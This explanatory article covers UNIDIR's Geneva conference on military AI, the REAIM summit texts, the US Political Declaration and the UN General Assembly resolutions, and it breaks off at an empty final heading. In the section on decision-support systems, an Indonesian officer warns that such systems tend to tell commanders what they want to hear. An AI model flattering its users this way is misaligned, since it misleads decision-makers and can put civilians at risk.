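# UNIDIR's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics and the international governance of military AI

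## What is UNIDIR's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, a two-day public meeting in Geneva. Diplomats, military officers, company staff and researchers meet to discuss how armed forces use artificial intelligence and what rules should apply. UNIDIR has held the conference twice, in March 2025 and June 2026. Participants do not negotiate or adopt texts. Governments do that elsewhere: at the REAIM summits on "Responsible AI in the Military Domain", which the Netherlands and South Korea began outside the UN; under a US-led Political Declaration of 2023; and in the UN General Assembly, through resolutions 79/239 and 80/58.

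### The institute behind it

UNIDIR is part of the UN but not part of the Secretariat, the officials who work under the Secretary-General. The Union of International Associations' directory entry *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)* dates UNIDIR's founding to 1 October 1980, after a General Assembly resolution the previous December. In June 2025, UNIDIR researcher Yasmin Afina told an audience to think of it as a think tank within the UN, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025).

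The UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters also serves as UNIDIR's board of trustees and oversees its budget and programme. UNIDIR lists 15 board members, including Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator now at Stanford; Anton Khlopkov, who directs a research centre in Moscow; and Zhihua Dong, a Chinese diplomat. The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the board. Robin Geiss has been director since April 2021 and reports to the General Assembly every year.

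Most of the money is voluntary. According to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), the institute took in $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million the year before. The UN's regular budget supplied about 6% of that, most of which pays for the director and one other senior officer. Nearly all the rest came from 44 donors, led by the European Union and Germany with roughly $2 million each. All five permanent members of the Security Council gave something, though the sums are very uneven: the United Kingdom gave $388,085, Russia $100,000 and China $20,000. (The United States gave $149,589 and got back about twice that in refunds.)

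Donors tightly earmarked 44% of their 2025 funding for UNIDIR and restricted another 49% to broad programmes, which left 7% for UNIDIR to spend as it chose. In its 2024 annual report, UNIDIR described unstable voluntary funding and the decline in unearmarked money as a risk to its autonomy.

Even so, the arrangement suits governments that distrust one another. A Russian or Chinese official can sit on a UNIDIR panel beside a Western one without conceding anything, because nothing either says there commits a state. UNIDIR prints a disclaimer to this effect on its agenda. Russia and China also give UNIDIR small amounts of money, which suggests that both governments accept it as a host. The drawback is that UNIDIR's conclusions have no legal force. Its mandate is to do research and give advice, and states take on international obligations only by consenting to them.

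### Two distinctions

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The usual example is a munition that circles over an area after launch, picks up the signal of an enemy radar and dives on the radar. States discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UNIDIR describes these weapons as "a very specific subset of military AI".

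The UN uses the term "AI in the military domain" for all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting support, although UN consultations under that title concentrate on uses other than autonomous weapons. These include decision-support systems, which sift reports for a commander and propose courses of action, and software that searches satellite images for signs of troop movements. UNIDIR has published a study of 18 military applications of AI beyond weapons.

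The distinction matters because a rule about weapons can fail to cover these systems. A decision-support system doesn't fire weapons, and a human still gives the order, but the system's output may determine whom the order targets. Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian Navy commander who studies information warfare, warned at the June 2025 session that Digital Watch recorded that such systems tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that a commander under pressure may accept an answer that confirms existing beliefs.

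Rules can be binding or voluntary. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. If one of them breaks it, the others can accuse it of violating international law, and some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, add inspections. A voluntary commitment is a public promise. A government that breaks one may lose trust or face embarrassment, but it has broken no law. The existing laws of war bind armed forces whatever tools they use, including AI, but states have no treaty written specifically for military AI.

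UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is a voluntary guideline for companies, which can ignore it without legal penalty. UNIDIR wrote it with the UN human rights office.

### From a roundtable to a conference

The conference grew out of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), a much smaller group that UNIDIR and Microsoft launched in March 2024 at Bellagio, Italy. In the policy brief that followed, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) made the case for the group. They argued that private companies do much of the research on AI and provide much of the funding, but states and outsiders have no established framework for working together on its military uses. Including companies, they argued, would give governments better evidence and win the companies' support for any resulting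 rules. The argument is reasonable, though Microsoft helps fund the programme that produced it, according to the brief's acknowledgements.

UNIDIR (2026) has since described the gap as one between two groups that seldom talked to each other. Lawyers and diplomats usually treated military AI as a question of international law and global norms, while engineers and companies treated it as one of technical design and corporate governance. At the 2025 conference, Gosia Loj, who helps lead the institute's technology programme, called it "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset (UN News, *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*).

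UNIDIR noted when it published the brief that most people at Bellagio came from companies and research institutes, with a few selected officials. The participants settled on six themes: building a knowledge base, building trust, the human element, data practices, managing a system over its whole life, and destabilisation. According to UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024), RAISE met again in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, days before that year's REAIM summit there, to work out how to apply the themes.

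UNIDIR lists 26 members on its *RAISE* page and notes that some others prefer not to be listed. The listed members include scholars from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a department head at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, a Kenyan defence official, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, and two Microsoft directors. Membership does not imply any particular position on security questions.

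### The two editions

The first conference took place on 27–28 March 2025, online and in Room XXVI of the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. It followed RAISE's programme on a larger scale, and the agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025) has one block of sessions for each of the six Bellagio themes. One opening panel was made up of UN officials, and another included people from Microsoft, Mozilla, a South African defence research unit and two smaller firms, Advai and Comand AI. Between the panels there were "lightning talks" of five or ten minutes and "deep dives" of about half an hour, with posters displayed outside the room. The Dutch defence ministry used one of these sessions to explain how it had built its AI strategy.

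UNIDIR fills much of the programme through an open call for abstracts, short summaries of proposed talks. For 2025 it received more than 245, from authors of 53 nationalities. For 2026 it asked for submissions on technology, governance or concrete uses, and offered to pay all expenses for one outstanding author in each category. It also asked donors for money to bring more people to Geneva. RAISE members were still prominent. Excluding UNIDIR staff, nine of the publicly named RAISE members appear on the 2025 agenda and seven on the 2026 agenda.

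The second conference followed on 18–19 June 2026, again at the Palais and online, straight after a UN meeting of states on the same subject. UNIDIR had prepared the ground with follow-up reports on the first edition, beginning with Afina and Mannsperger (2026), in *AISE Markers Series*, and used the event to launch a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The programme had four themes, according to the agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026):

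- "Technology 101" covered the basics, among them bias, testing and AI agents that act with little supervision.
- "Applications and integration" dealt with AI in use, from attacks on image-reading software to tools for veterans' mental health.
- "Stakeholder perspectives" gave time to investors, companies and speakers on Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America.
- "Reflections for the present and the future" turned to international norms, to links with other fields of disarmament, and to two closing panels of diplomats.

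In one session, Matthew Kennedy of the Oxford Internet Institute and Nathan Heath of Syntony asked whether the laws of war can govern deepfakes of prisoners of war. The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to shield prisoners from insults and public curiosity, but its drafters in 1949 had the display of real prisoners in mind, so it is harder to apply to fabricated videos. A panel discussed investors, a group that arms control talks rarely reach. Michael Adams of Palantir, a US company that sells data software to armed forces, gave a half-hour demonstration called "Building blocks for AI Governance".

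A session on norms between the United States and China featured Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, R. David Edelman of MIT and the Brookings Institution, and Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation. Tsinghua and Brookings already lead an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and security, so the session brought an existing channel into public view.

### How many people came

About 500 people attended the 2025 conference in Geneva. UNIDIR first wrote of "nearly 500 participants", and its director later reported to the General Assembly that more than 500 had attended in person and another 6,000 online.

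For 2026 UNIDIR states that the conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide". This almost certainly measures something different from the figures of 500 and 6,500, so it is not evidence of explosive growth. In the director's report, "reached" describes publicity. Campaigns for the institute's flagship events and its anniversary "reached more than 1 million people" in 2025, while all 175 of its events that year drew about 21,000 participants in total. The 320,000 probably includes people who saw a post or a clip. UNIDIR's web pages on the 2026 conference give no figure for attendance in Geneva, so they don't show whether it rose or fell from the year before. The director's report on 2026, which should appear in mid-2027, may settle this.

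### Sponsors and companies

Microsoft is the only sponsor that UNIDIR names in its text for both years. It was UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, which organised the 2025 conference, and UNIDIR (2026) called it a co-sponsor in the press release for the 2026 conference. South Korea also supported RAISE in 2024. Other companies sent speakers. One panel in 2026 included speakers from Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, Microsoft and the UN human rights office. By a rough count, a quarter of the 60 or so people on that year's agenda work for companies. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although Google had sent a speaker in 2025.

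At their best, companies are candid about how the technology behaves. In 2025 David Sully, the chief executive of Advai, a London firm that tests AI systems, told the conference that such systems fail "all the time" and that making them go wrong is easier than people think. He also saw no practical way yet to police an international rule against AI-guided weapons, a problem that diplomats tend to avoid. Sully once worked for the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests, and nuclear weapons leave forensic traces that inspectors can look for, but AI-guided weapons leave no such traces. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI was frank about his firm's commercial interests, saying "We are a private company – we look for profitability as well," according to UN News.

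Valli's remark is also the basis for the objection. Companies that sell to armed forces have a stake in which rules states adopt, and a UN platform lends them respectability. They need not be acting in bad faith. Sully calls himself a big supporter of regulation, and a firm that tests AI systems would also gain from rules that required testing. Outsiders also cannot easily check what a vendor tells them. At the June 2025 session, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a RAISE member, doubted that companies would open up their algorithms, because they guard this material as intellectual property.

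The sharpest challenge at that session came from George Aden Maggett, a judge at Egypt's Supreme Court. He asked who is accountable when technology companies in rich countries hold the power and people in poorer countries suffer the harm, and he cited civilian deaths in current wars involving AI-enabled weapons. He was criticizing corporate power in general and did not single out UNIDIR's choice of sponsors. His criticism is still relevant to the choice of speakers, since neither year's agenda has one from Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

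It is hard to say how much influence Microsoft's money buys. The company gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2025, about 2% of the institute's revenue, and another $30,000 in the first three months of 2026. That is far less than several governments give, and too little to steer the institute as a whole. It could have more influence within RAISE, whose funding He described as a worry. UNIDIR's published accounts list contributions by donor, not by project, so they don't show how much of the conference Microsoft paid for.

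## What have the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration committed states to?

Outside the UN, states have made general, legally non-binding promises about military AI in the outcome texts of the three REAIM summits and in the US-led Political Declaration. Governments that endorse a REAIM text mostly invite one another, along with companies and researchers, to act, while those that endorse the Declaration undertake to carry out its measures themselves.

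### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands held the first summit with South Korea on 15–16 February 2023. About 2,000 people came for two days of open panels, and 80 states took part in a closed meeting on the second day. The organisers did not invite Russia. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, 57 states endorsed the outcome, including the United States and China. Press reports at the time gave the figure as 60. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the outcome. Neither did Austria, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

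Most of the 25 points in REAIM's Call to Action (2023) record opinions, with the endorsers recognising risks, stressing the need for good data and calling for more research. Their firmest promise is to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. They also invite states to write national strategies, train people and exchange good practice, and warn that armed forces may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly or do inadvertent harm if they adopt it before enough testing. A government could endorse all of this without changing what its armed forces do, which probably made it easier for the United States and China to endorse the same text.

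### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea held the second summit on 9–10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. More than 90 states sent representatives and 61 supported the outcome text, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States was among them. China, which had endorsed the 2023 text, did not support this one, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The hosts excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, while India and Israel attended but did not endorse the text, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

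REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) is more specific and lists the uses that may need the most attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

States also went further on human control in Seoul than in The Hague, where they had written about human responsibility and oversight. In Seoul they called for appropriate human involvement, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". A commander can be held responsible for a strike afterwards even if software effectively chose the target, whereas control means that a person shaped the decision before the strike. The word "appropriate" still lets each state decide how much control is enough.

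The endorsers called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, which the 2023 text did not mention. "Informing" is the more demanding requirement, because a president who personally orders a launch still relies on the software that identified the incoming missiles, and on a plain reading the clause covers that software too.

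### A Coruña, February 2026

The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to 4–5 February 2026, when Spain hosted it in A Coruña. Only 35 states endorsed the outcome at the time, as Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. That was about a third of the countries present. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 states, still 16 fewer than in Seoul. It includes Austria, which stayed out in 2023, but not the United States, China or Russia.

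Several delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). China's reasons may be different. Jin, an analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, argues that Beijing finds "responsible use" too vague and fears that the framework would lock in a Western technological lead. This is not an official explanation.

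REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) is the most practical of the three texts. It recommends training operators before they use a system, including testing requirements in procurement, keeping audit trails, reporting incidents and naming an official in each government to coordinate the work. It also suggests that states could share their methods for legal review and consider arrangements for talking to each other in a crisis. It warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them, and mentions artificial superintelligence.

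However, the 2026 text omits the nuclear clause and the phrase about human control over the use of force. The closest replacement for that phrase is a line that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The endorsers describe the new text as building on the earlier ones, so states that signed in Seoul have not withdrawn any commitments. But a state that endorsed only the 2026 text would have made no promise about nuclear weapons.

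### The commission and the regional consultations

The Dutch government used the first summit to launch the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that was to write strategic guidance for governments and others, with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies as its secretariat. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), South Korea launched the resulting report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. The report influenced the A Coruña text, in which the endorsers took note of it by name, highlighted its emphasis on risk-based governance and oversight, and asked states to follow a "responsible by design" approach from the earliest planning of a system.

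UNIDIR was involved through the regional consultations before the summits. South Korea and the Netherlands organised five of them in 2024, with Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye as partners. Four were in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and the fifth, for Europe and North America, was online. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research school, thought the most important thing about them was that smaller and poorer countries were heard. UNIDIR published its reflections on the meetings in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024).

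UNIDIR had a more formal role before A Coruña. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands ran five further consultations with France, Kenya and Pakistan, and UNIDIR facilitated them, according to its *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). UNIDIR did this work for the summit hosts, separately from its own conference. The resulting report and the A Coruña text both cover procurement, testing and incident response. One may have shaped the other, or both may reflect what the same governments had been asking for. The endorsers of the A Coruña text cite the Global Commission and the Secretary-General's report but do not mention UNIDIR. The Netherlands and South Korea also help to fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the 2024 report, as Afina acknowledges in it.

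### The Political Declaration

The US State Department announced the Declaration at the Hague summit on 16 February 2023. The first version had 12 guidelines, including one to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called the Declaration a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks.

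The United States then revised the text, and the November 2023 version has ten measures and no nuclear guideline. Among the current versions of the four documents, only the Seoul Blueprint includes a commitment on nuclear weapons.

Under the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications". Each system should have well-defined uses, and states should test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration also covers bias, staff training and documentation.

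Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who worked on the Declaration, and the army lawyer Chris Jenks explained it in a commentary of the same name. Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that the term "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems and even payroll software. They also show that much of the text came from existing US policy. The measure on bias derives from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and most US autonomous weapons already had to undergo the kind of senior review the Declaration calls for. The United States therefore mostly endorsed what the Pentagon already required of itself.

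Support for the US Political Declaration grew quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the figure at 47 later that month. It had reached 54, not including China, by the first plenary meeting, which the State Department hosted on 19–20 March 2024. The meeting drew 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

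The Declaration now looks dormant. No US-led meeting, new endorsement or working-group product from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, though neither has any announcement that the United States has ended the initiative. In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn wrote of the training and assistance "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that REAIM take over some of it. The endorsers in Seoul acknowledged the Declaration in their text, but those in A Coruña left it out of their list of related efforts. The 2025 merger of the State Department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, which DiNanno (2026) described to the Senate, may have disrupted the work. In December 2025 the United States also voted against the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in the General Assembly, so its loss of interest extends beyond the Declaration.

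### What if a state buys targeting software?

Suppose an army buys a system that combines drone video with intercepted signals and marks buildings as likely military targets. An officer looks at each suggestion and decides whether to approve a strike. The army's government has endorsed both the A Coruña text and the Declaration.

Both texts suggest testing a system for a defined use before buying it. If a vendor has tested software on desert bases, for example, the army should not use it in a crowded city without further tests. The A Coruña text recommends that states put such tests into procurement rules and "consider" a risk assessment that covers harm to civilians. Under the Declaration, the army's staff should be able to audit the vendor's methods and data sources. Vendors may be reluctant to allow this, so the army would need to write access into the contract.

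Legal review is less straightforward for software that only makes suggestions. The A Coruña recommendation covers AI-enabled "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", and a government might argue that such software is none of these. The Declaration covers it, because it applies to every military AI capability, but includes legal review only as an example of the "appropriate steps" a state could take.

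Once the system is in use, the A Coruña text is stronger on the officer's role because it says the software should not replace human judgement. The Declaration calls for training users to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine recommends. Unlike the A Coruña text, it also explicitly calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems and includes the ability to shut a system down. If a strike went wrong, the A Coruña recommendations on audit trails and incident reports would help investigators find out why.

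Neither text sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for review, so an army could give its officers a few seconds per target and still claim to comply with both.

Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the auditing measure gives no access to anyone beyond a state's own defence establishment, so nobody outside the state would check its compliance. Endorsers of the Declaration promise to release "appropriate information" on how they carry it out, but there is no deadline, standard form or body to read the results. Under the A Coruña text, sharing information is voluntary and subject to national security.

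### Are voluntary texts worth having?

The most obvious advantage of a voluntary text is speed. The Declaration had 54 endorsers 13 months after its launch, and a state can endorse such a text without its parliament having to ratify it. By contrast, states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, in a forum where any one of them can block a decision, and they still disagree about which weapons the talks should cover.

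Another advantage is that armed forces take part as well as diplomats. South Korea's defence ministry co-organised the Seoul summit, and Horowitz and Kahn describe REAIM as a bridge between diplomats, who tend to concentrate on restrictions, and armed forces, which want to learn how to use AI safely. A procurement officer can do more with advice on test requirements than with a general principle. If enough armies adopt the same testing and review routines, these may become normal practice, and later rules could build on them. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) made a similar case for the Declaration, calling it a blueprint for a growing consensus.

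This is plausible, but the texts give no way to check whether it is happening. Without reports in a common format, an outsider cannot tell an army that changed its testing after endorsement from one that changed nothing. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the 2023 commitments weak, and on verification that is hard to dispute.

Membership is also self-selected, and the states most likely to endorse are those that already do roughly what the text recommends. All NATO members had agreed to similar principles in 2021, before either initiative existed. Some states also told the Secretary-General that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts within it. Support is much wider inside the UN, where 171 states backed the latest Dutch and South Korean resolution in committee in October 2026, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to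 use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. But voting for a resolution that mainly arranges more discussion commits a government to less than promising how its army will buy software.

The loss of the major powers is the most serious problem. China endorsed only the first and vaguest REAIM text, and the United States endorsed the first two but not the third. The change of administration in Washington is a better explanation for the US withdrawal than the increasing specificity of the texts, because the United States had written and promoted a Declaration more demanding than anything REAIM had produced by then. This suggests that a later government could rejoin as easily as this one left.

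Horowitz and Kahn advise the middle powers to carry on without worrying much about whether the United States and China take part. Doing so would still help smaller armed forces that are buying their first AI systems and have few people to test them, but it would do little to restrain the two countries that lead in the technology.

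## How did military AI reach the UN General Assembly, and what has it decided?

The Netherlands and South Korea, partners since the first REAIM summit, took military AI to the General Assembly in 2024 and have sponsored a resolution on it every year since. Through these resolutions, the Assembly has affirmed that existing international law applies to AI in the military domain, asked governments for their views and arranged for them to meet, but it has not set any new rules for armed forces.

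The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, votes on each resolution in October or November, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. All 193 UN members sit in both, so the second result is usually predictable. No single state can block a text in either. Governments have no legal duty to follow the Assembly's recommendations, but UN staff must carry out its instructions, which is why the most concrete results so far are a report and a meeting.

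### Resolution 79/239

The First Committee approved the original draft in autumn 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and the abstentions included Belarus and Ethiopia. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to HCSS, the Dutch think tank that served as the Global Commission's secretariat. The United States voted in favour.

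The main legal provision of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024) is its opening paragraph, which affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, the laws of war and human rights law, applies "throughout all stages of the life cycle" of military AI. That cycle starts before design, includes testing, sale and procurement, and ends when an army retires the system. On this reading, an army can't leave legal compliance solely to the commander who approves a strike. If engineers trained a targeting system on data that makes it bad at telling civilians from fighters, the legal problem may have begun with them, or with the officials who bought it.

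However, the resolution limits this affirmation to "matters governed by" international law, so if no existing rule covers the sale of a piece of software, it does not create one. That probably made it easier for governments that want no new law to support the resolution.

The sponsors also carried over some wording from Seoul. In the preamble, the Assembly recognises a need for safeguards, "including measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". REAIM's Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported, had used almost the same words three months earlier. More than twice as many states supported the UN version, though a preamble only gives background and does not call for action.

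The resolution then asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". States were already discussing those weapons elsewhere, and the Secretary-General had reported on them in 2024. Leaving them out let governments that disagree about banning them discuss other military uses of AI. The two subjects are hard to separate in practice, because software that recommends a target to an officer could, with few changes, send the target straight to a weapon. Several states later told the Secretary-General that any discussion of military AI should include autonomous weapons.

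### What governments told the Secretary-General

The Office for Disarmament Affairs wrote to governments on 12 February 2025 and gave them until 11 April to reply. Their replies take up much of the UN Secretary-General's 151-page report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), dated 5 June. Bruun and colleagues note that it was the first report by a Secretary-General on the subject.

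Thirty-one states, about a sixth of the UN's members, met the deadline, as did the European Union. Fifteen of the 31 are European, counting Russia, and only one, Egypt, is African. The United States was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not reply in time. The Secretary-General also invited views from outside government. A dozen civil society groups responded, including Stop Killer Robots, but Microsoft was the only company that did.

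Governments saw speed as a chief advantage of AI, which can quickly search surveillance data, pick out threats and help a commander decide what to do. Several states expected AI to make fewer errors than people, and some thought it could reduce the danger to civilians. Governments also listed uses further from combat, such as scheduling repairs, disposing of unexploded bombs, monitoring ceasefires, checking compliance with arms control agreements and investigating civilian casualties.

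Speed was also one of their main worries. If AI shortens the time between spotting a target and striking it, officers have less time to think, and a crisis between two armies that both rely on fast software could escalate before either government meant it to. Other concerns were:

- operators who trust a system too much
- biased data, or data that an enemy has deliberately corrupted
- systems whose workings nobody can explain
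- dependence on outside suppliers
- the spread of the technology to armed groups
- AI in nuclear command systems, or in the hands of someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Both lists can be right, since a system that protects civilians in one operation may endanger them in another. The summary contains no data on how often either happens.

The Assembly had also asked for a catalogue of the norms that states had proposed. Many of these also appear in REAIM and the Political Declaration: legal review of new weapons, well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, trained operators and a responsible chain of human command. States disagreed more about human control. Many insisted on it, and some wanted the standard to be "meaningful human control". Others replied that such phrases are too poorly defined, and one objection was that "meaningful human control" could hold back legitimate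 research. Several states opposed norms for "responsible" use, the term REAIM itself uses, arguing that the idea lacks consensus.

The summary rarely identifies who held these views, so it is hard to tell how much support each one had. For example, Argentina asked for a clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses, but the summary introduces the same idea with "it was suggested". Readers have to go through the annexed replies to find out how many governments suggested it.

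States were just as divided about what to do next. Some wanted a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present. Several proposed an open-ended working group, a UN body that every member state can join and that usually meets over several years to agree on recommendations. The summary also records a view that any new UN process would be inappropriate for now.

In his own conclusions, António Guterres, the Secretary-General, recommended that the Assembly take "concrete steps" that autumn towards a new, dedicated and inclusive process on military AI. He called the Assembly's statement on international law "an important baseline" but said important questions remained about how the law applies. He urged the nuclear powers to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also encouraged states to consider regional confidence-building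 measures, such as exchanging information, so that neighbours are less likely to misread each other.

### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

The sponsors proposed something smaller. The Dutch delegation told the First Committee that it had consulted a "cross regional core group" of supporters and held open consultations, according to a United Nations transcript. Under the resulting draft, states would hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 to discuss the Secretary-General's report, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) would then write a factual summary for the First Committee, according to UNODA's meeting page. The draft did not set up a working group or a negotiation.

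The committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. UNODA dates the adoption to 1 December, but some accounts give 5 December, the date printed on the document.

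The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. The US delegation explained its change of vote by saying that the new resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A three-day meeting with no power to decide anything could not create such a regime by itself, but the delegation was objecting to where such meetings lead. That concern had some basis, because the Secretary-General had recently asked for a dedicated UN process, and some governments openly want one to end in binding law.

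Unlike the 2024 text, this one included a meeting, and Donald Trump had since succeeded Joe Biden as president. The change of president probably explains more. Klare connects the vote with Trump's call for American "global dominance in artificial intelligence". In early 2026, the United States also objected to a much milder proposal, an agenda item on emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission, which only makes recommendations. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), its reasons were similar to those it had given earlier, when it called determining the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty.

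The Assembly also adopted a separate resolution on nuclear weapons, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom, which had not opposed the general resolution on military AI, joined Russia and the United States in voting no. Only 15 months earlier, in Seoul, the United States had endorsed a promise of human control over nuclear decisions. Governments seem much more willing to support a discussion of military AI than a demand about particular weapons.

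### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges, held on 15–17 June 2026, were the first UN gathering of their kind on military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The agenda opened with a "scene setting" session, in which officials went over resolution 80/58 and the Secretary-General's report before the Dutch and South Korean representatives spoke (UNODA, 2026). Researchers, companies and campaign groups took part alongside governments. The United States and some other countries did not attend.

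Experts described how armed forces already use AI to find targets and to recommend courses of action to commanders. Klare cites one targeting system, Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Many participants thought such systems made civilian deaths and unintended escalation more likely by speeding up decisions. Some also warned of the danger of AI in nuclear command.

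The proposals raised in the session on possible responses would affect armies very differently. The most far-reaching was a legally binding ban on AI in targeting, which would rule out software like Maven even if an officer approved every strike. Another was a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. This would leave a large gap, because an army could argue that its officer had made the decision and had only used the software for advice. The mildest proposal was to exchange information, which would not require any army to change how it fights.

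Participants reached no consensus on these options. Klare described Russia's representative as "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure. Most participants agreed that further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the months before the Assembly's autumn session to consider follow-up steps.

We found no published copy of the Office's factual summary. The accounts by Klare and Just Security describe the debate well, but neither includes the number of states that supported each proposal.

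Much of the meeting was about procedure. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Some said the group should focus on a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, because military AI as a whole is too broad for one group to handle well.

China supported a new process and had voted for resolution 80/58. It also used the US absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. But Just Security expects China to be cautious about any rule that would limit its own armed forces.

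Russia was less hostile to talks than its votes suggest. Its delegation said it could accept a multilateral dialogue if all the major powers took part and every decision required consensus. It called REAIM, whose hosts had excluded it, "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. It proposed the Disarmament Commission as a venue. The idea has some merit in principle, since all UN members belong to the Commission and it has experience in drafting recommendations. But the Commission works by consensus, and the American objection had already kept it from meeting formally that year. Just Security calls the proposal perhaps mischievous, which seems fair.

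The choice between consensus and majority voting matters more than the choice of venue. Just Security suggests that a working group bound by consensus might attract Russia and the United States, since either could block an outcome it disliked. But either could then block every outcome. A group that decided by majority could finish its work, and the Assembly has mustered the votes three times. But the group would be writing recommendations that two of the most important military powers had rejected in advance. Supporters of a new process reply that the United States could always join later, and that a forum is universal if every state may attend, even if some don't. These are good reasons to start without the United States, but the recommendations might still not affect what it does.

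### The 2026 resolution

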